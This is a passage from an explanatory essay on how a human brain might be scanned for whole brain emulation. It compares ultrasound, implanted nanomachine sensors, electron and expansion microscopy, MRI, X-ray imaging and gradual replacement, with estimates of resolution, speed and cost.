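The skull makes this far worse. For bone 0.7 centimetres thick, a typical figure for adults, the loss at 10 megahertz is

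22 × 10 × 0.7 = 154 decibels

on the way in and the same again on the way out. Only about one part in 10³¹ of the power would survive the round trip through the bone. At 1 megahertz the round trip costs about 31 decibels, which a scanner can cope with, but the wavelength is then 1.5 millimetres.

Ultrasound shows the blood supply well. Functional ultrasound picks up echoes from moving blood cells and tracks the changes in blood volume that accompany neural activity. Ultrasound localisation microscopy uses tiny gas bubbles injected into the bloodstream. Each bubble gives a strong, separate echo, and a computer can locate its centre with an error much smaller than the wavelength. By tracking many bubbles, researchers have mapped vessels around 10 micrometres wide in rats. In people, scanning through the thin bone at the temple, they have reached a resolution of a few tens of micrometres. But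 the bubbles stay inside the vessels, so tracking them more precisely would improve the map of the vessels but would not show axons.

### Measuring from inside the brain

An instrument inside the brain avoids having to work through the skull. Sandberg and Bostrom considered sending MRI receiver coils through the blood vessels, since doctors had already used a coil on the tip of an endoscope to image the digestive tract. Such a coil would image only nearby tissue, as the small coils of MR microscopy do, and it could puncture a vessel. Much of the brain is also probably too far from any large vessel to be imaged this way. Capillaries run everywhere, about 73 micrometres apart, but they average 8 micrometres in width, and blocking many of them would cause a stroke. Even if a coil were small enough to fit, water would still diffuse during the measurement.

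Implanted lenses have a similar problem. *Multiphoton Neurophotonics* describes lenses up to 1.5 millimetres wide that give a microscope access to regions centimetres deep. If surgeons could place a lens 1 millimetre wide every 4 millimetres across a human brain, and each lens could see 2 millimetres in every direction, the lenses would displace about 5 per cent of the brain and sever many of the fibres the scan was meant to trace.

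More ambitious proposals would put sensors beside every neuron. The trillion tiny machines in the roadmap come from a 2006 proposal by Strout, in which about 12 machines would record each neuron's activity. Correlations in the activity would then reveal the connections between neurons. In 1999 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas had analysed how such machines could sense neural activity and sketched a network of fibres in the living body that could carry 10¹⁸ bits per second. In 2005 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argued for monitoring all neurons and their chemical surroundings essentially in real time.

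There is a good case that physics allows microscopic sensors to scan the brain from inside. A sensor touching a neuron avoids the skull and the scattering caused by centimetres of tissue. A trillion machines of one cubic micrometre each would take up one cubic centimetre, less than 0.1 per cent of the brain. Freitas's network could carry 1,000 bits per second from every synapse, even if there are 10¹⁵ of them. Marblestone and colleagues suggest that future electronics might process a bit for about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so handling 10¹⁸ bits per second could take as little as 0.2 watts, compared with the roughly 15 watts the brain uses. Machines that could enter cells and follow fibres might also map the wiring and chemistry directly.

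Sandberg and Bostrom accept that machines this capable could probably probe cells and trace their connections, but they are unsure how the brain would react. The fibre network would occupy 30 cubic centimetres, about 41 per cent of the brain's normal blood volume, and could obstruct blood flow if it ran inside the vessels. Outside them, it would still take up about 2 per cent of the brain. They conclude that physics can set limits on what nanomachines do, but that nobody knows enough about how machines, cells and tissue would interact to estimate whether the scan is feasible. This is fair, because the favourable numbers above describe machines that nobody has built.

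Marblestone and colleagues analysed sensors closer to existing technology, using a mouse brain as the test case. They assumed the tissue could tolerate about 2 °C of warming, which limits the sensors to roughly 40 milliwatts of heat, and as a first guess they limited implants to 1 per cent of the brain's volume. Even 7.5 million electrodes, one for every ten neurons, would fit within that volume if their wires were about 400 nanometres thick. The heat limit is harder to meet. If the sensors were as inefficient as the wireless chips in electronic tags, reporting one bit per neuron every millisecond would produce about 8 watts, 200 times the limit. Two-photon microscopy at the same rate would deposit at least 10 watts.

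With the same allowance per gram, a human brain could absorb roughly 100 watts. Digital circuits in 2013 used about 10⁻¹⁵ joules each time they switched a bit, so Freitas's 10¹⁸ bits per second would have produced at least 1,000 watts. Marblestone and colleagues noted that lower voltages could cut this only three- to tenfold, and that larger reductions would need a new kind of switch.

Recording has improved much since then, mostly through other methods. Zanichelli and colleagues report that electrodes now record several thousand neurons at once, up from a few hundred in 2008. They also report that calcium imaging, which uses fluorescence to follow neural activity, has reached about a million neurons in the mouse cortex. That is little more than 1 per cent of a mouse's neurons. No method has yet recorded every pulse from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal.

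Marblestone and colleagues also thought that ultrasound might power tiny implants and carry their data out. A 10-megahertz signal from the middle of a human brain would lose a tolerable 38 decibels or so before reaching the skull, but the receivers would have to be placed beneath the skull. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) lists "neural dust with ultrasound" among the approaches that David Dalrymple, a co-author of the 2013 paper, believed do not work.

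Another proposal in the 2013 paper is to use engineered enzymes to write each neuron's activity into DNA inside the cell, which would avoid both electronics and heat. But reading the record throughout the brain and matching it to a map of the cells would require removing the tissue.

### Could recorded activity replace a map of the wiring?

Even with working sensors, Strout's scheme would have to infer connections from activity. A neuron that regularly fires a few milliseconds after another may be receiving signals from it. But a third neuron might be driving both, or the signal might pass through several others on the way. Recording every neuron would help rule out these alternatives, but Zanichelli and colleagues write that passive recordings are often not enough to determine a model's parameters. They recommend switching chosen neurons on or off and measuring how the others respond.

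The amount of data is not the main obstacle. Marblestone and colleagues estimate that a neuron firing five times a second produces at most about 45 bits of information per second, or 4 × 10¹² bits per second for a whole human brain. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, and recording a synapse's strength takes perhaps five more, so a list of 10¹⁴ synapses would need about 4 × 10¹⁵ bits. The brain could in principle produce that much information in under 20 minutes, but much of its activity is repetitive or reflects what the person is seeing and doing, and many synapses have little effect on that activity.

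Stimulating neurons directly would give clearer evidence, but stimulating all of them at ten per second would take about 270 years. Stimulating many at once would be faster, but the responses would be harder to tell apart. Stimulation can also strengthen or weaken synapses, and the roadmap requires a scan to leave the brain's state largely unchanged.

Some connections may leave no trace in the recording. A silent synapse has the structure of a synapse but lacks working AMPA receptors, the proteins that pass on fast signals, so it transmits almost nothing while the receiving neuron is at rest. Learning can switch it on. An emulation built only from recordings made before then would lack that connection and might not learn as the original would. *Activation of silent synapses driven by emerging technologies* describes how STED can show the arrangement of AMPA and other receptors at a synapse,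 but this is again structural imaging at the nanometre scale. Rarely active neurons pose a similar problem. Marblestone and colleagues note that up to 90 per cent of some cell types, in some regions, may be effectively silent, for instance firing less than once every ten seconds.

Memories are also difficult to capture from recordings of brain activity, because a person may not think of a childhood holiday for decades and no experimenter could prompt someone to recall everything they remember. If memories consist mainly of synaptic strengths, prompting may not be necessary, because the same synapses also take part in everyday activity and a long enough recording might reveal how strong they are. But this works only for synapses that are active during the recording and measurably affect the neurons they reach, and a rarely used memory may depend on synapses that don't meet both conditions.

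Sandberg and Bostrom thought it unclear whether activity alone would reveal the brain's connections and memories. They mention that the nanomachines could instead trace the connections physically, which would amount to a structural scan from inside the brain.

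## Why is destructive scanning still the assumed route?

Researchers already map brain tissue synapse by synapse, but only in small volumes of dead tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom call destructive scanning the technologically simplest approach. Preserving and cutting a brain removes most of the obstacles to scanning a living one, and electron microscopy can then resolve the synapses. The main remaining problems are speed and scale. Scanning will also probably work on dead brains before living ones, because dead brains are easier to scan.

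### What preservation and cutting make possible

A preserved brain has no pulse or breathing to move it, so a scan can take years. Cutting errors and instrument drift remain, but engineers can control them far better than they can control a heartbeat. The tape-collecting slicer described in the roadmap kept its knife within about 10 nanometres of the intended position.

Freezing a brain to preserve it stops its water from diffusing, but chemical fixation mainly locks proteins in place and leaves the water liquid. This diffusion matters a great deal for MRI. It does not affect electron microscopy, because technicians replace the water with resin.

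Dead tissue can also take much more radiation. Sandberg and Bostrom report that vitrified tissue, cooled so that its water turns to glass instead of ice crystals, tolerates about a thousand times the X-ray dose without structural change. Halving the voxel width requires 16 times the dose, so a thousandfold increase improves resolution only about 5.6 times.

Destructive scanning is still the assumed route mainly because cutting the brain exposes its interior to high-resolution imaging. Light and ultrasound cannot show fine detail in the middle of an intact brain. Electron beams penetrate only about a micrometre of tissue, but that is enough to image all of a slice 50 nanometres thick. By 2008, most of the electron microscopy methods in the roadmap could already show the vesicles (tiny sacs of neurotransmitter) inside individual synapses.

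The argument that a dead brain would be scanned before a living one applies to any scanner that records structure, but not to methods that depend on living cells, such as nanomachines that infer connections from neurons' activity. Nanomachines that can physically follow the nerve fibres, however, could also do so in a preserved brain, where they would not have to avoid harming the patient.

### How fast is electron microscopy?

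Some electron microscopes image the exposed face of a block of tissue, shave off and destroy that layer, then image the next. This gives only one chance to record each layer, so the microscope has to image everything at full resolution. Researchers can instead collect the slices on tape and keep them, take a coarse image of the whole volume, and return to the parts that need more detail.

Sandberg and Bostrom compared the two methods for a 10-cubic-millimetre block of visual cortex. At 2008 speeds, a block-face microscope would have taken about 2,000 years to image it. Imaging slices on tape would have taken 200 years, because the slices accept a stronger stain. Tracing a circuit of a few hundred neurons through the same slices might take only months, since only a thousandth of the volume would need fine images.

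For a human brain, they assumed 1,000 slicing machines, each ten times as fast as the existing one, working for 3.5 years. The slices would go to 1,000 microscopes with 1,000 beams each, and every beam would record a million voxels per second. If only a tenth of the brain needed full resolution, the imaging would take

(1.1 × 10²⁰ voxels) ÷ (10¹² voxels per second) ≈ 3.5 years

They offered this "very tentatively" and thought that 1,000-beam microscopes could exist within ten years. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the best machines in 2025 had 91 beams. Each beam is about 40 times as fast as the roadmap assumed, so a 91-beam microscope can record 3.6 billion voxels per second in bursts. Downtime and sample changes reduce the average to 100–200 million. A thousand of these microscopes would take 17 to 35 years to scan the roadmap's tenth of a brain.

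That is slower than the roadmap hoped, but still a large improvement. One current microscope could image the 10-cubic-millimetre block in about 15 months instead of 200 years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that twenty microscopes could image a complete mouse brain at 10 nanometres per voxel in four years. A human brain is about 2,800 times as large, so imaging one in the same time would take about 56,000 microscopes, or 7,000 with 20-nanometre voxels. An advanced microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million.

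### How much has anyone mapped?

The complete maps so far come from very small animals. Davi Bock's laboratory captured the 21 million electron microscope images behind the map of a fruit fly's brain published in 2024, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* presents a later map that adds the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. That map contains 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*.

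| Tissue | Volume | Share of the brain | State of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female fruit fly, brain | 0.04 mm³ | all | complete, about 140,000 neurons |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 0.054 mm³ | all | complete, 166,700 neurons |
| Mouse, visual cortex | 1 mm³ | 0.2% | about 120,000 neurons, some 1,700 axons proofread |
| Human, temporal cortex | 1 mm³ | 0.00007% | about 16,000 cells, 104 proofread |

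The next target, the mouse hippocampus, is about ten times larger and makes up 2–3 per cent of the mouse brain. Google's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds* describes a project with Harvard, Princeton and others to map it.

Much of the labour goes into proofreading, as the last column of the table shows. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, but it sometimes splits one neuron in two or joins two together, and people have to correct these errors. In the human sample, this took more than 3.5 hours per neuron. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take about 150 million years of full-time work. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a newer AI system, PATHFINDER, made proofreading 84 times as fast on high-quality images. The same gain would still leave about 1.8 million years of work, so tracing a whole human brain would have to be nearly automatic.

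The cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron in today's money for the worm *C. elegans*, the first to be completed, to around $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Zanichelli and colleagues project about $1 by 2030. A human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 per neuron and $86 billion at $1. Both figures are probably too low, because a human brain has about 20 times as much tissue per neuron as a larval zebrafish's. Microscope time alone would cost about $1.9 trillion with 10-nanometre voxels, even at the bottom of Zanichelli and colleagues' range of $1,000 to $5,000 an hour.

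Data storage is a smaller obstacle. The images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), but compression has shrunk such images up to 128-fold without spoiling the tracing. At that ratio, they would fill roughly 16 to 22 exabytes. A project could also discard images once software had traced them.

Zanichelli and colleagues call mapping at the scale of a mammal's brain technically challenging but not fundamentally limited in the way whole-brain recording appears to be. Mapping a human connectome is far beyond any existing laboratory, but more microscopes, cheaper microscopes and better software would bring it closer. Adding more MRI scanners, however, would not produce a finer image of a brain than the best single scanner can.

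### Expansion microscopy with light

Expansion microscopy makes fine structures easier to see by enlarging the tissue itself. Technicians embed a slice in a gel, loosen the chemical structure that holds the tissue together, and add water. The gel swells and pulls the tissue apart evenly. A 16-fold expansion makes a 50-nanometre axon 800 nanometres wide, which is large enough for an ordinary light microscope to resolve.

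In 2025, researchers used a method called LICONN (light-microscopy-based connectomics) to trace neurons in mouse cortex. Its resolution was about 20 nanometres across the slice and 50 nanometres in depth, relative to the original tissue. They traced the cells with algorithms first developed for electron microscopy, according to Google Research's *A new light on neural connections*. Zanichelli and colleagues report accuracy comparable to the best electron microscopy results.

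LICONN also records chemistry. Fluorescent labels picked out proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, and others revealed gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells that electron microscopy usually misses. This is a considerable advantage if an emulation requires information about what each synapse does.

LICONN is still slower than the best electron microscopes. It imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours, so one microscope would need about a million years to image a human brain, while a 91-beam electron microscope would need about 220,000. But LICONN used a standard, fairly cheap microscope. Another light microscope, ExA-SPIM, costs $175,000 to $250,000 and records 946 million voxels per second, but it can't resolve detail finer than 250 nanometres in expanded tissue. If someone could build a microscope with ExA-SPIM's speed and price and LICONN's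 resolution, about 4,800 of them could image a human brain in four years, and the equipment would cost roughly $1 billion.

Nobody has built one, and the specimen would be unwieldy. A 16-fold expansion in each dimension increases volume 4,096-fold, so a 1.4-litre brain would swell to about 5,700 litres. But the method needs far fewer cuts than electron microscopy. At 50 to 70 micrometres per slice, a human brain would need 2,000 to 2,800 slices, compared with about 2.8 million for electron microscopy.

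Molecular barcodes could make the tracing more reliable. In a method called PRISM, viruses deliver genes for 18 marker proteins, and each neuron makes its own combination of them. Software can then recognise two pieces of the same neuron across gaps of hundreds of micrometres. In mouse tissue this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. But neurons must make the proteins while alive, so a human donor would need gene therapy throughout the brain before death. Zanichelli and colleagues note that a recently developed virus injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of cells.

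### Could a scanner image a preserved brain whole?

Scanning without sectioning would avoid lost and damaged slices and leave the brain available for another scan. MRI is the obvious candidate because it can already image an intact head. In 2019, researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital published images of a fixed human brain with voxels 0.1 millimetres wide, after about 100 hours in a 7-tesla scanner. A voxel of that size contains about 60 neurons and 150,000 synapses on average. Smaller voxels require much more signal averaging, so scanning with voxels 0.01 millimetres wide would take 1,100 to 11,000 years on the same equipment. Those voxels would still be 200 times wider than the thinnest axons.

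Freezing the brain stops diffusion but makes the signal fade much faster. In liquid water, molecules tumble so quickly that the magnetic influences of neighbouring protons average out. In ice the molecules are nearly fixed, so the protons fall out of step within roughly 10 microseconds instead of 10 to 100 milliseconds. Such a brief signal is hard to record and blurs the image. With a magnetic field gradient of 0.1 T/m, the blur would be about 7 millimetres.

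Sandberg and Bostrom suggest keeping the brain at −1 °C to recover some of the signal. This probably works because some of the water in tissue is still liquid at that temperature, but liquid water also diffuses. They are right that MRI could accompany a destructive scan, for instance to record the brain's overall shape before cutting, but it cannot replace one.

A related technique, magnetic resonance force microscopy, resolves much finer detail. It replaces the coil with a tiny magnetic bead and a flexible lever, which detect the force from the nuclei. By 2004 it had reached 80-nanometre voxels, but in a volume of only half a cubic micrometre. It works close to a surface, so a whole brain would still have to be cut.

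X-rays have come closest to tracing neurons without ultrathin slices. Technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals to make the membranes stand out. Holographic nano-tomography has resolved details below 100 nanometres in a 0.3 × 0.2 × 1 millimetre block. Another method, ptychography, computes an image from the scatter patterns of overlapping X-ray beams. In 2023, researchers who used it on very cold tissue in a radiation-resistant resin reported a resolution below 40 nanometres, enough to see individual synapses. Tracing every 50-nanometre axon would require still finer images. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a theoretical limit of roughly 10 nanometres for frozen tissue.

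The largest X-ray project gives up this resolution for speed. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of about ten synchrotrons (particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays), plans to image a human brain at 0.3 micrometres. At the 1 cubic millimetre per minute it has reached, the scan would take about 2.7 years. It would show cells and long-range fibres but not synapses, and the team would still cut the brain into sections 2 to 3 millimetres thick.

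X-rays may therefore make ultrathin slicing unnecessary, but some cutting would probably still be needed. Stains and preservatives have to soak into the tissue, and laboratories routinely get good results only with samples about 1 millimetre thick. Even so, 140 slabs would be much easier to handle than 2.8 million slices. The donor would still have to be dead, because neither the staining nor the radiation dose is compatible with living tissue.

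### What a dead brain cannot supply

A preserved brain has no electrical activity, so a map of its wiring leaves many properties of its neurons uncertain. Different combinations of cell and synapse settings can produce similar activity, and researchers need recordings to choose between them and to check the finished model. In the mouse project, the team recorded about 75,000 neurons over six days before preserving and mapping the same piece of cortex.

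No one can record the activity of every neuron in a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe recordings from eight neurosurgery patients that captured 596 neurons in total and at most about 100 at once. They think recording every neuron may never be possible. They propose studying flies, fish and mice to learn how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, then applying those rules to a human connectome.

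If function could be predicted from structure, an emulation would not need detailed recordings from the person it copies. But this problem is still unsolved, and rules learned from mice may not fit human neurons. Coarser records of the person's brain activity and behaviour could help test the result. This is a good reason to study living brains before a destructive scan, though it does not make a non-destructive structural scan any easier.

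Some steps of a destructive scan can be repeated, which partly answers the objection that it allows only one attempt. Slices kept on tape can be imaged again, with different stains if necessary, but a failed preservation or a torn series of slices would be a permanent loss. Laboratories usually preserve an animal's brain as they kill it, and the human cortex sample came from epilepsy surgery, but a brain left for hours after an ordinary death may lose detail that no later scan can recover.

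The most serious drawback is that the original brain does not survive. Someone who wanted a copy but also wanted to go on living could not use this method, and someone near death would have to hope that the emulation worked. Whether a successful emulation would count as the same person is a philosophical question that does not affect which scanning method is easier to develop.

### Gradual replacement

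The roboticist Hans Moravec proposed a way to avoid destroying the brain all at once. A machine would replace a conscious person's brain piece by piece with artificial parts. Each part would exchange the same signals with the rest of the brain as the tissue it replaced, so the person could keep thinking throughout. In the end, only the artificial system would remain, and its contents could be copied elsewhere.

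Gradual replacement appeals because of its continuity, since if the person notices no change at any step, there seems to be no point at which they die. But the philosopher John Searle argued that conscious experience could fade during the process even as outward behaviour stayed the same. Either way, gradual replacement still destroys the original brain, though more slowly than destructive scanning does.

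Sandberg and Bostrom object that the method is technically very complex. The machine would have to scan a living, changing brain while connecting to it at a scale below a micrometre, without disturbing its function. Technology capable of this could certainly scan a brain by taking it apart, so they expect destructive scanning to come first.

This is a strong reply about which method would come first. Each artificial part would need to imitate the missing tissue in real time, so the engineers would already have to know how to emulate that piece of brain. With a dead brain, they could scan first and work out the model later, with no patient depending on the result. But people may not choose the method that is invented first, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that gradual replacement might eventually become the preferred method if non-destructive scanning proves impossible.
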